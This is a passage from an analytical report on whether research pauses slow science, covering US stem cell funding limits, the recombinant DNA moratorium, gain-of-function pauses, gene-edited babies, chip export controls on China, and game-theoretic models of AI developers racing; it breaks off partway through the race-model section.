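A research moratorium usually leaves more people free to continue than an arms treaty does. If a government stops paying for an experiment, companies, charities and other governments can still pay for it. If scientists agree not to do it, any one of them can go ahead anyway. These moratoria have still slowed research, for anywhere from a few months to several years. The best evidence comes from American stem cell research, where economists measured who slowed down and how quickly they recovered.

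### Stem cells and federal money

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, which makes them valuable for research and perhaps for treatments. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. Obtaining the cells meant destroying embryos, which many Americans opposed. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal grants could support research only on existing cell lines, which are populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory. Scientists could still create and study new lines with company, donor or state money, but those who also had federal grants needed a separate laboratory for this work. Few of the eligible lines were suitable for treatments, because mouse cells had contaminated most of them.

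In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) estimated how much the 2001 Bush policy slowed American stem cell research. They compared it with American research on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, but the policy applied only to stem cells, and laboratories couldn't easily move from one field to the other. The study needed this comparison because stem cell research was new and other countries' share of science was rising, so a change in American output after 2001 could have had other causes.

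The economists took 16 important stem cell papers from before the policy and 51 on RNA interference, and counted how many later papers by American and foreign scientists cited them. Suppose that before the policy, Americans wrote as many of the citing papers as foreigners did in both fields, and that afterwards they wrote 80 for every 100 foreign papers on RNA interference but only 40 for every 100 on stem cells. The economists used RNA interference to estimate what would have happened to stem cell research without the policy, so in this example the policy's estimated effect is the drop from 80 to 40, or 50 percent.

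By this method, American output was 35 to 40 percent below the expected level in the years after the policy. The gap was 51 percent in 2001, 59 percent in 2002 and 2003, and 29 percent from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 it was no longer statistically significant.

The policy itself can have had little effect on the 2001 figure, because Bush announced it in August and a project takes six months to a year to produce a paper. Furman and colleagues attribute the figure to uncertainty, since the new administration had put grant applications on hold and scientists didn't know what would follow. If they are right, researchers held back because they expected a restriction, before anyone knew its terms. But American stem cell research may also have been losing ground for some other reason, in which case the policy didn't cause all of the later gap.

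Scientists at the richest institutions recovered first. Output at the top 25 American universities fell by about 33 percent on average, compared with 46 percent at other American institutions, and almost completely recovered after 2003. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. Foreign collaboration also helped, as papers that Americans wrote with colleagues abroad fell behind only in 2001. Several states later paid for research that the federal government would not support, but little of their money had arrived when the recovery began. Replacing federal money was hard work for many scientists. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was limiting his effort in the field because it had been so time-consuming.

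Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, reached a different conclusion. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells and found that, after a brief lag, the policy had no significant effect on total American output. They divided other countries into those with flexible rules and those that restricted the research, and compared each group's share with its share of two unrestricted fields:

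| Share of the world's papers, from 1998 or 1999 to 2010 | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34 percent | 29 percent | 34 percent |
| Countries with flexible rules | 54 percent | 43 percent | 37 percent |
| Countries with restrictive rules | 11 percent | 28 percent | 25 percent |

Restrictions in other countries made the American share of embryonic stem cell papers look healthier. When Germany, Japan and others published less, the United States should have gained some of their share, but it gained none relative to its share of RNA interference papers. For every 100 papers that countries with flexible rules published on each topic, Americans published 92 on RNA interference but only 63 on embryonic stem cells, a gap of about 31 percent. The gap is only about 7 percent when the comparison is with other stem cell research.

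The disagreement therefore depends largely on which comparison is better. Furman and colleagues also found little effect outside 2002 and 2003 when they used other stem cell research as the comparison. They considered it a poor one because scientists who couldn't use embryonic cells could move into that research, making the two fields follow a similar path. This objection is convincing, so the policy probably did hurt American research, though some of the gap may reflect faster work abroad. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people in the field described American reluctance as an opportunity.

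The size of the drop is less certain than its existence. The 16 core papers averaged about 32 citations a year each, or roughly 500 a year in total, but Vakili and colleagues found only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells in the five years after Thomson's paper. So most of the papers Furman and colleagues counted probably cited this work but were about something else. Their early figures may reflect American interest in the field more than the number of experiments.

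There is even less evidence that the policy delayed the field as a whole. Furman and colleagues report no significant change in worldwide output relative to RNA interference. The policy mainly targeted the creation of new cell lines. Bush kept federal money out of this work but did not prevent much of it. *Differential Impact of Science Policy*, as Vakili and colleagues summarise it, found that American scientists fell behind in creating new lines, while countries with flexible rules did more of it.

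### The moratorium that scientists kept

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make *recombinant DNA* by joining DNA from different species, and to insert it into bacteria, which then copied it. Some worried that harmless bacteria might become dangerous and escape from the laboratory. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would combine bacterial DNA with DNA from animal viruses. The group urged caution with other animal DNA but did not ask anyone to stop using it.

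Many scientists protested the moratorium, but all of them observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Berg's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004) gives the same account, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. The halt lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and decided, though not unanimously, that research should resume under strict safeguards.

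In July 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned these into detailed guidelines. Riskier experiments needed better-sealed laboratories and weaker bacteria. For some work, scientists had to use strains so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Congress and several states considered laws but passed none. The NIH could still influence most scientists because it paid for the great majority of the research and could withdraw its money.

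The National Library of Medicine's history concludes that the moratorium, which scientists followed almost perfectly, slowed progress briefly and that common rules then helped research move forward safely. As Downs and colleagues' argument suggests, compliance may have been high because the moratorium was easy to follow. Berg's group asked scientists to give up only a few kinds of experiment until a conference could discuss them, and most of those scientists had careers to build on the technique afterward.

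They also had no products to sell yet, but this was changing. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Stanford applied for a patent on gene cloning in November 1974, during the moratorium, on behalf of Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had both signed Berg's letter. The moratorium covered only experiments, so the application did not violate it, but it embarrassed colleagues who were telling other scientists to go slowly. In April 1976, Boyer co-founded Genentech, which planned to use gene cloning to make drugs. Companies that took no NIH money did not have to follow the NIH guidelines.

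The first well-known breach came the next year, in a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, that was trying to clone the insulin gene. A researcher there, apparently by mistake, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The scientists learned of the breach on 4 February 1977 but kept studying the resulting bacteria for a time before destroying them. The breach happened during a race for a valuable drug, under rules more demanding than the original moratorium, but one incident doesn't prove that commercial pressure weakened compliance.

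Berg says that scientists have since done hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented hazard to public health. The moratorium is therefore good evidence that scientists can stop together, but not that stopping prevented harm. Berg doubts that the approach would work as well for stem cells or genetically modified food. In 1974 the scientists raised the alarm themselves, before an organised opposition had formed, and they agreed that the research should continue if it could be made safe. There is no such agreement between people who think it is wrong to destroy an embryo and those who want to study its cells.

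### Virus research and the funding pause

*Gain-of-function* research gives a virus or other organism new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. Supporters say it helps countries prepare for pandemics, but critics fear it could cause one. In January 2012, influenza researchers announced a 60-day halt to some of this work on bird flu, which they later extended to a year. In October 2014, after a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It asked scientists with other funding to stop voluntarily.

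The funding pause affected about 20 projects at first, and the NIH soon exempted roughly half of them. The pause delayed the remaining projects by about three years, until December 2017, when the government lifted it and began to review risky proposals one by one. Foreign laboratories funded by their own governments could continue throughout.

There were too few projects to estimate the effect on the field as Furman and colleagues did for stem cells. But even a small reduction may have been worthwhile, because the main fear was an accident, and fewer projects meant fewer chances of one. In *Self-Regulation of Science*, Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) mention the funding moratorium among recent events that seem to show that scientists can't regulate themselves, but they argue from the history of recombinant DNA that self-regulation can work.

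In May 2025, President Trump issued an executive order with a broader restriction, one day before a 2024 policy on risky research was due to take effect. He told agencies to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) claimed that researchers had used subjective readings of earlier policies to evade oversight. Harvard Medical School told its scientists that research meeting the order's definition was on hold in the meantime.

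The new policy was nearly 11 months late. The administration released it on 28 July 2026, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy bans federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research outright and adds review and reporting requirements for all life sciences research. The ban has no end date and replaced a temporary halt that had lasted almost 15 months.

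The policy addresses two weaknesses of the earlier pause. The 2014 pause named particular viruses, and other rules relied on lists of pathogens. Officials must now consider what a project might lead to, whichever organism it uses (Cobb, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, 2026). This makes it harder to avoid the rule by choosing an unlisted organism, but it leaves more to judgement, which was the White House's complaint about the old policies. The government has also restricted funding for some research in "countries of concern" and in countries whose oversight falls short of American standards, according to the text of the policy (ASPR, *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy*, 2026).

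A funding ban can't stop a company or a foreign government from paying for the work. Lathrop GPM's *Trump Executive Order Restricts Funding for Dangerous Gain of Function Research* notes that the 2025 order also called for a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" such research in the United States when it is done without federal money. Tracking it would at least show how much continues with private money, which nobody could say about the 2014 pause.

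### Gene-edited babies

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos, so any resulting children can pass the change on to their own. CRISPR, a cheap and precise editing tool, made this realistic, and in 2015 leading scientists called for nobody to attempt it yet. *Trust in Science* compares their call with the 1974 moratorium because in both cases private discussions led to a published letter and then to a conference. Many countries also had laws against heritable editing.

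In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had created twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child came from another of his embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) summarises a talk by the Stanford law professor Hank Greely, who said that China changed its law and that He served three years in jail. He is now free and has resumed gene-editing research without the government's support.

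The norm did not prevent the birth of the first gene-edited child, which came about three years after the 2015 statement. It has done much better at limiting the number of such children, since no further births have become public in almost eight years. The punishment probably helped by showing that a scientist who broke the norm could lose his career and his freedom, even in a country that many people had expected to be permissive.

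There was less agreement about what to do next. In March 2019, specialists from seven countries called for a global moratorium, as the Genetic Literacy Project's *Call for moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019) reports. The director of the NIH supported them, but BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* reports that stem cell scientists disagreed about it. So the violation strengthened enforcement in China but did not produce agreement on a formal moratorium elsewhere.

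Low demand for embryo editing also makes it easy to overestimate the norm's effect. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) gives lack of medical need as one of its main arguments against the practice. If few patients need a procedure and its safety is unproven, most doctors would avoid it even without a moratorium.

Companies may be a harder test of moratoria. In 2025, American start-ups including Manhattan Genomics and Preventive set out to develop embryo editing. That May, three organisations in the field had called for a ten-year global moratorium, according to the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). Their statement has no legal force, as BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes. They repeated the call in November, objecting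 to "commercial efforts to normalize" the practice in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025).

The alliance that joined this call represents biotechnology companies, among others. Many of these companies edit or replace genes to treat patients who are already ill, and they have a commercial reason to defend the norm because another scandal over gene-edited babies could damage their business too. The start-ups would benefit commercially from a weaker norm.

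The moratorium would stop pregnancies from edited embryos, but laboratory research on embryos continues. In June 2026, ISCT highlighted a report that a newer method of editing human embryos had fixed some mutations and created others. If scientists solve this problem, the safety argument for the norm will weaken, and a company that wants to break the norm will have a better technique than He Jiankui had.

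### Which kind of limit lasts longest?

The Bush policy left Americans free to do any stem cell experiment that someone other than the federal government would pay for. Most countries with restrictive rules banned at least some of the research, whoever paid for it. The restrictive countries in Vakili and colleagues' data produced 11 percent of the world's papers on embryonic stem cells, less than half their share in the other two fields. The shortfall in the United States was smaller to begin with, and American scientists made up most of it within six years.

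Part of this difference may arise because countries that restrict embryo research probably have fewer scientists who want to do it and fewer donors willing to fund it. But Germany and Japan are strong in related fields, and each had only about half its usual share in this one, so their rules probably caused much of the shortfall. Those rules did not slow the work in Britain, Israel or Singapore.

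A funding limit is easier to introduce than a law, but how long it works depends on how quickly scientists can find other money. Harvard took about three years to find it, while a less famous university might never do so, and large experiments with no commercial value may have no other funder. A professional norm can apply to scientists regardless of who funds them or where they live, but it lasts only as long as they agree on the danger. The recombinant DNA moratorium ended after seven months because its supporters had planned it that way. The norm against gene-edited babies has no fixed end and has kept such births rare for over a decade.

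Scientists and governments often combine these methods. The NIH guidelines made funding conditional on following rules that scientists had largely written, and China enforced an international norm with prison sentences. In AI, the leading developers pay for their own research, so a limit on public grants would hardly affect them. Their staff might respect a norm, but many have far more money at stake than the biologists of 1974 did. A law could bind the companies whatever their staff believed, but only in the countries that passed it.

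## Have chip export controls slowed Chinese AI despite smuggling?

A government can slow developers abroad by blocking sales of what they need. The United States has tried this since October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. This is the closest case to a partial pause on AI, because only some countries impose the restriction and smugglers have evaded it on a large scale. Researchers have tested Chinese models throughout, so we can compare the chips China lacked with the models it built.

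The controls are not a pause, because American developers carried on. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* cites national security adviser Jake Sullivan's September 2022 call for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. According to Epoch AI's index, American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, so the controls can hardly have delayed the first appearance of any capability. They may even have made new capabilities appear sooner by leaving American companies more chips. But they do show how a chip shortage affects developers who do not intend to stop.

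### What Washington restricted, and what China received

The first US controls covered chipmaking equipment and particular companies, such as Huawei. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted advanced AI chips in general, and a year later it tightened the limits, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, then developed the H20, a weaker chip that complied with the rules. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before April 2025, when the US government required a licence for them too. The US government relented in July, but the Chinese government then restricted imports of the H20.

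In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much stronger chip. The formal rule followed in January 2026. Its conditions included a 25 percent tariff and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity sold to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to one million chips.

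Far fewer H200s reached mainland China than the rule could have allowed. Washington approved ten buyers, but Beijing withheld permission for large-scale imports, and about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Even if all ten buyers had received that many, the total would be a tenth of the maximum. According to Mathur (2026), *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*, Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter ending on 25 October, while its data-centre business earned $107.6 billion.

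On 16 November 2026 the Trump administration moved to limit chip sales to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access, The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports. The next day Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, but gave no reason. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had already been refusing most deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

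The shortage in 2026 was therefore partly Beijing's own choice. An H200 makes about as many calculations per second as Nvidia's older H100, the chip researchers use as a unit of computing power. So the H200s waiting in Hong Kong had nearly as much computing power as the chips smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's central estimate.

### How many chips got through?

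In 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed that smugglers would get hundreds of controlled chips into China that year, or possibly a few thousand. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), CNAS believed that smuggling was significantly undermining the controls. Its central estimate for 2024 was 140,000 smuggled chips, with a 90 percent range of 20,000 to 800,000.

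Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100 equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier reached a lower figure of 452,000, partly because he assumed smugglers were moving older chips.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways, from supply and from demand. For supply, it added up the diverted or missing chips described in indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. It lowered this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undiscovered cases. The result was about 530,000. For demand, it multiplied the number of sellers that journalists had found in China by a plausible yearly volume for each, then added some for buyers who didn't use these sellers. This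 gave about 700,000.

The agreement is reassuring, but the two figures aren't fully independent because some of the same chips probably appear in both. Two alleged cases account for almost 90 percent of the chips in the supply-side figure, and courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations. The assumption that investigators discover about a quarter of all diversion comes from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to how often chip diversion is discovered.

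Trade records provide separate evidence on smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the difference as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. A sixfold gap is unusual, although countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

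On the central estimate, smugglers supplied about a third of China's AI compute, but only 3 percent of the world's. Estimates of China's total share depend on what they include. Excluding smuggled chips, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's customs data since 2022, about 10 percent is in China, including chips made there, and 72 percent is in the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts compute that Chinese companies rent abroad and estimates China's share at about an eighth of the world total.

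The share of the controls' effect that smuggling cancelled depends on how many chips China would have had without the controls. Its legal imports and domestic production came to roughly 1.2 million H100 equivalents. If it would otherwise have had 4 million, about a fifth of the world's stock, then the controls removed 2.8 million and smugglers replaced 660,000 of those, or 24 percent. Across Epoch AI's range of smuggling estimates, the share would run from 10 to 57 percent.

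The figure of 4 million is only an illustration, and it may be too high. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they might have bought fewer chips than American companies even in a free market. If China would have had only 2 million without the controls, the same smuggling would have cancelled more than 80 percent of the controls' effect. Any extra chips that Chinese manufacturers produced because of the controls would raise leakage further.

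### How short of compute is China?

China's largest known AI data centre, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, holds about 81,000 H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Chinese factories can't close this gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The immediate obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep an AI chip working. Epoch AI expects that even in 2028, Nvidia will have 11 times as much of this memory and get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte. Together, these would give Nvidia about a hundred times as much compute, so Huawei would produce only about 1 percent as much as Nvidia.

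Chinese developers also describe a shortage of chips. In July 2026, a transcript circulated of a private meeting between investors and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies. According to OKdiario's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* (2026), Liang said that talent was not the bottleneck and that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. At the end of 2025, xAI, a leading American developer, had roughly 30 times as many. Liang blamed the shortage for weaker models, fewer experiments and difficulty keeping the best staff, according to Spider's Web's *DeepSeek miał być wart 74 mld dol. Jeden wyciek zmienił wszystko* (2026).

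DeepSeek hasn't confirmed that the transcript is genuine. Bloomberg reported that the company paused a fundraising round after the leak, which suggests the meeting at least took place. Liang was also talking to people whose money could buy more chips, so he had a reason to stress the shortage.

Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that a Huawei executive has claimed the opposite, that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions. But Huawei sells the main substitute for Nvidia's chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei's chips delayed the training of a DeepSeek model, and that DeepSeek still produced most of its output on Western hardware at the time. The SemiAnalysis report is more persuasive than either man's general claims because it describes a particular project that fell behind.

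### How far behind are Chinese models?

Estimates of how far Chinese AI models trail American ones range from almost nothing to about eight months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old (CAISI, 2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this later Chinese model was about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber skills. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026).

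| Comparison | Reported gap |
|---|---|
| Best American and Chinese models, March 2026, in Stanford's index | 2.7 percent |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on tests that DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| Open-weight and closed models since January 2026, by Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks, by CAISI | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 overall, by CAISI | About 6 months |
| Chinese and American models since 2023, by Epoch AI | 7 months on average |
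| DeepSeek V4 Pro overall, by CAISI | About 8 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On a set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100, both too close to the maximum to show much difference in ability. On a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Public tests are also less reliable because developers can prepare for them or accidentally train on the answers.

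Popularity rankings can also hide a gap between models. The website Arena ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). A week later, British and American government testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. On a separate set of 41 tasks, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best models achieved on 20. Most people who vote on chatbot answers never ask for anything that would reveal this difference.

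The estimates also compare different groups over different periods. Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month gap covers open-weight models from any country, during only a few months of 2026. Its seven-month estimate covers Chinese models over three years, so a recent improvement would barely change it. A percentage difference in test results also doesn't translate directly into time, because 2.7 percent might represent many months if models are improving slowly on that test.

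Private tests of difficult tasks are the best guide to dangerous capabilities. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, so it might have an interest in finding a large gap. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and Epoch AI's longer-run average is close to CAISI's figures. A lag of four to eight months is therefore more credible than no lag.

### Why isn't the lag longer?

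The lag is surprisingly short given how much less compute China has. The compute behind notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The United States has seven times as much compute as China, which is equivalent to about 17 months of growth at that rate. A country's total compute is only a rough guide to how much its best developer can use, but Chinese developers are clearly making up some of the difference in other ways.

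One way Chinese labs keep up is by copying American models and published methods. If copying supplies most of their progress, the measured lag will change little even when the controls greatly slow China's own research. Gan's formula for the steady gap between a follower and a moving leader shows why. Suppose again that China would have had 4 million H100 equivalents without controls, instead of about 1.9 million with smuggling. By his square-root rule, its own research would then have gone about 1.5 times as fast.

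If copying supplies four-fifths of Chinese progress, as in Gan's main example, a lag that is six months today would have been 5.3 months without controls, so the controls added less than one month. If copying supplies only two-fifths, the lag would have been 1.8 months without controls, so they added more than four. In both cases the controls slowed China's own research by about a third. We therefore can't infer that slowdown from the lag without also knowing how much Chinese developers copy. The slowdown would also matter much more if American developers stopped, because there would be less to copy.

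Chinese developers have also learned to do more with fewer chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips in just under two months. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 3 percent of them at a time. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that this cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 33 compared with using all of them. It finds Meituan's account technically plausible, though LongCat performs below the leading models.

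Chip scarcity probably encouraged these savings, but even companies with plenty of chips want to train cheaply. American companies can adopt any method that Chinese developers publish and run it on more hardware. Efficiency therefore helps China reach a given level of AI capability sooner, but doesn't necessarily help it overtake the United States.

Chinese companies can also get around a shortage by renting chips. Until November 2026, American rules generally allowed them to use restricted chips in data centres outside China. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that around 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were available to rent. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new limits on remote access might cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. That is several times the yearly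 rate of Nvidia's licensed sales to China, so renting may have been a much larger source of compute than legal purchases. If so, the United States restricted ownership of chips much more tightly than their use.

Nvidia doesn't expect to lose that revenue, because other customers are waiting for its chips. Many of those customers are probably American, so the rule could speed up the leading developers while slowing Chinese ones.

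### Did the controls work or backfire?

Supporters of the controls point to the compute gap and to Chinese complaints about it. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that even if Huawei increased its chip production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still have less than half of Nvidia's output. It warned that if the United States exported three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. On this view, the controls are working because China can't easily replace the chips it can't buy, and loosening them would give up the US advantage.

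Cunningham estimates that it takes eight to ten Huawei chips to replace one of Nvidia's current GB300 chips for training. He calculates that 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips could train a model like Kimi K3 in about 49 days, while the same number of GB300s could in theory do it in about five. A six-week delay in the final run is tolerable, but that run may use only a fifth of a project's compute, and the chip shortage also slows all the experiments that come before it.

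The argument that the controls backfired mostly concerns later years. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that conceding the Chinese market was a disservice to the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). If American companies can't sell to China, Chinese chipmakers gain customers, money and experience they would otherwise have struggled to get. Once their chips are good enough, the United States can no longer slow Chinese AI by withholding its own. Nvidia stood to profit from more sales, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

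There is some evidence that the controls have sped up China's shift to domestic chips. Chinese companies have delivered 1.65 million AI chips, and Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen below 60 percent, according to Tom's Hardware. DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng reportedly told investors that the restrictions had sped up work on alternatives. He predicted that Huawei could end Chinese developers' dependence on Nvidia within a year, according to TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026). Cunningham thinks the controls increasingly influence how Chinese developers design their models, rather than whether they can build them.

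China has made less progress than the number of chips suggests, because most Chinese chips are much weaker than Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware still puts China's AI chips five to ten years behind, and Epoch AI's forecast of a 1 percent share in 2028 makes the independence that Liang predicted look unlikely. Beijing's refusal to admit the H200s also weakens Huang's argument. If the government would rather leave 600,000 Nvidia chips in Hong Kong than let its companies depend on them, more American sales would not have kept Chinese chipmakers out of the market.

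But Beijing may be this determined only because the controls showed how easily Washington could cut off supplies. China supported its own chip industry long before 2022, so the controls did not create that policy. They probably made Chinese companies more willing to go along with it, since buying Huawei's chips became a way to protect themselves as well as a patriotic duty.

Chip export controls have probably slowed Chinese AI so far, despite smuggling, though nobody has shown by how much. Smugglers supplied a large share of China's chips, but the country still had only a small share of the world's total. The effect over a decade is much less certain, because the controls hurt Chinese research first and any benefit to Chinese chipmakers comes later.

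The history of the lag isn't enough to show whether the controls slowed Chinese AI, because Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the first controls, and Chinese companies were still using chips that they had bought earlier or that the first rules allowed. The limits on remote access may allow a better test, which would compare companies that lose different amounts of compute at the same time. If the limits take effect, companies that relied on rented chips should fall behind those with their own, such as Meituan, even though both can copy the same American models. If the companies that rented keep up, either compute matters less than supporters of the controls believe or the limits are easy to evade.

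The chips in Hong Kong could provide more evidence. If Beijing lets them in and the lag shrinks over the following year, the shortage was probably holding Chinese developers back. The developers' later orders would also help show whether the controls backfired. If companies went back to Nvidia as soon as they could, that would show that Huawei still depended on a protected market, while staying with Huawei would support Huang's warning. Huawei output well above 1 percent of Nvidia's in 2028 would also support it, provided the chips were made with Chinese memory and not smuggled parts.

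## Do rival AI developers slow down when one of them does?

When one developer stops, its rivals may relax because they are less likely to lose, or work harder because they have a better chance of winning. Estimates of catch-up time usually assume that they do neither and carry on as before. The chip export controls can't show which reaction is more likely, because the American developers never slowed down. In 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their work while competitors continued.

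### A race with one winner

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between the teams.

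Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, its rival can win with a safety level just below s − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If the rival lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. It therefore holds back only if

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can set its safety level at 0.6 without the rival undercutting it, which leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.8, the rival would choose a level just below 0.5, and the chance of disaster would rise to about 50 percent.

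In this model, a rival uses any restraint beyond that limit to win instead of slowing down too. The limit is lower when there is more enmity between the teams or when the lead is smaller. Surprisingly, disaster becomes more likely in the model when teams know more about each other's capabilities. The teams choose only once, which may describe a final sprint, but AI companies compete for years and can respond to what the others do.

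### Why rivals slow only a little

Gan applies similar reasoning to three AI developers, each of which puts a constant share of its compute into capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the business of all three. A developer that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, such as market leadership.

A developer that slows down makes all three businesses safer, but it counts only the benefit to its own. It also bears the whole cost of arriving late. Gan calculates how much a further month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a developer accepted it:

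hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Gan sets the number of developers, N, at three and the monthly rate at which they discount later income, r, at 0.25 percent. κ, which measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning the prize, is 0.075, and π, the prize's share of the industry's value, is one half. The hurdle is then 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent a month.

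A common rule for all three developers would have a hurdle of only 0.25 percent. It would account for the danger to everyone and slow all the developers equally, so none would fall behind. In the model, the developers rush through an 18-month period with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The best common rule would lengthen that period to 69 months and lower the chance to 6 percent.

Gan then fixes one developer's research share at a lower level and lets the other two respond. His formula for arrival dates gives the finishing times in the table.

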